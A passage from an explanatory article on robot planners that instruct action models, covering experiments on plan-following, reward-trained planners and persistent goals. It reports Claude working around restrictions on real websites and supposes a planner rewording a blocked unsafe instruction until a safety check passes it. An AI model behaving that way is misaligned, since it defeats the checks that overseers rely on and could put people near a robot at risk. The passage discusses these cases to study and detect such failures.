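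They also measured how much each input affected the movement, relative to drawing new random noise. Erasing the target had only 0.6% of the noise's effect, while changing the instruction had 158% and changing the main camera image had 281%. The expert also received the camera images and the instruction, so it had learned to act without the targets, just as some VLAs learn to act without their written reasoning.

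When Xie and colleagues strengthened the plan's influence by simply feeding the target into every layer of the expert, success fell to 15%. The distance to the target nearly equals the sum of the movements the expert must predict, so during training the expert could rely on that distance and neglect the camera images. A better version added noise to the targets in training, hid them 15% of the time and used the extra connections only while the movement was still rough. Success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 points. On a real robot, the same changes raised successes from 46 to 51 out of 60, too small a difference to be sure of.

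This experiment is only indirect evidence about systems such as Gemini Robotics, because its plans were numbers, both parts belonged to one model, and the action expert also received the original instruction. In the suitcase example, the VLA works from the orchestrator's instruction, so it can't use the user's full request. It can still act on the scene alone and do whatever it usually does there, in which case the planner can only detect the mistake and try again.

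Wulff and colleagues tried to make descriptions and movements match more closely in a system that pushes blocks around a table. They trained a separate model to score how well a description fits a movement. The system then produced several pairs of descriptions and movements for the same scene, and they trained the planner further to favor descriptions from high-scoring pairs over those from low-scoring ones. The resulting movements were about as good as those produced by training on human-written descriptions.

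This training updated the planner but not the VLA. It can teach the planner to choose instructions that the VLA carries out well, or to describe more accurately what the VLA was going to do anyway. Either would help a person predict the robot's next movement, but only the first would give the planner more control over that movement.

### Planners trained on results

A readable plan is less reassuring if the planner has learned to get results in ways its developers didn't intend. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have routinely trained reasoning models with rewards for correct answers and completed tasks. ER 2's model card lists its training data but doesn't discuss rewards. Even if a robot's VLA has only copied demonstrations, the planner that instructs it may therefore have been trained on outcomes.

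In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. Those incidents didn't involve robots, and they don't prove that rewards were the cause.

An orchestrator could fail in a similar way. If a safety check blocks "move the knife past the child", the planner might reword the instruction until the check accepts it, without making the movement any safer. Each attempt is in words, so a person could find the pattern in the system's records, but a check that looks only at the latest instruction would miss it.

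Planners may also keep goals for much longer in the future. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a progression from single actions to "standing roles", in which a robot takes continuing responsibility for part of a household's work. The robot's lasting goal could be an entry in the planner's memory that people can read and delete. To test whether the robot also had a lasting goal in its weights, an experimenter could delete the entry, assign unrelated tasks and see whether the robot kept returning to its old job.
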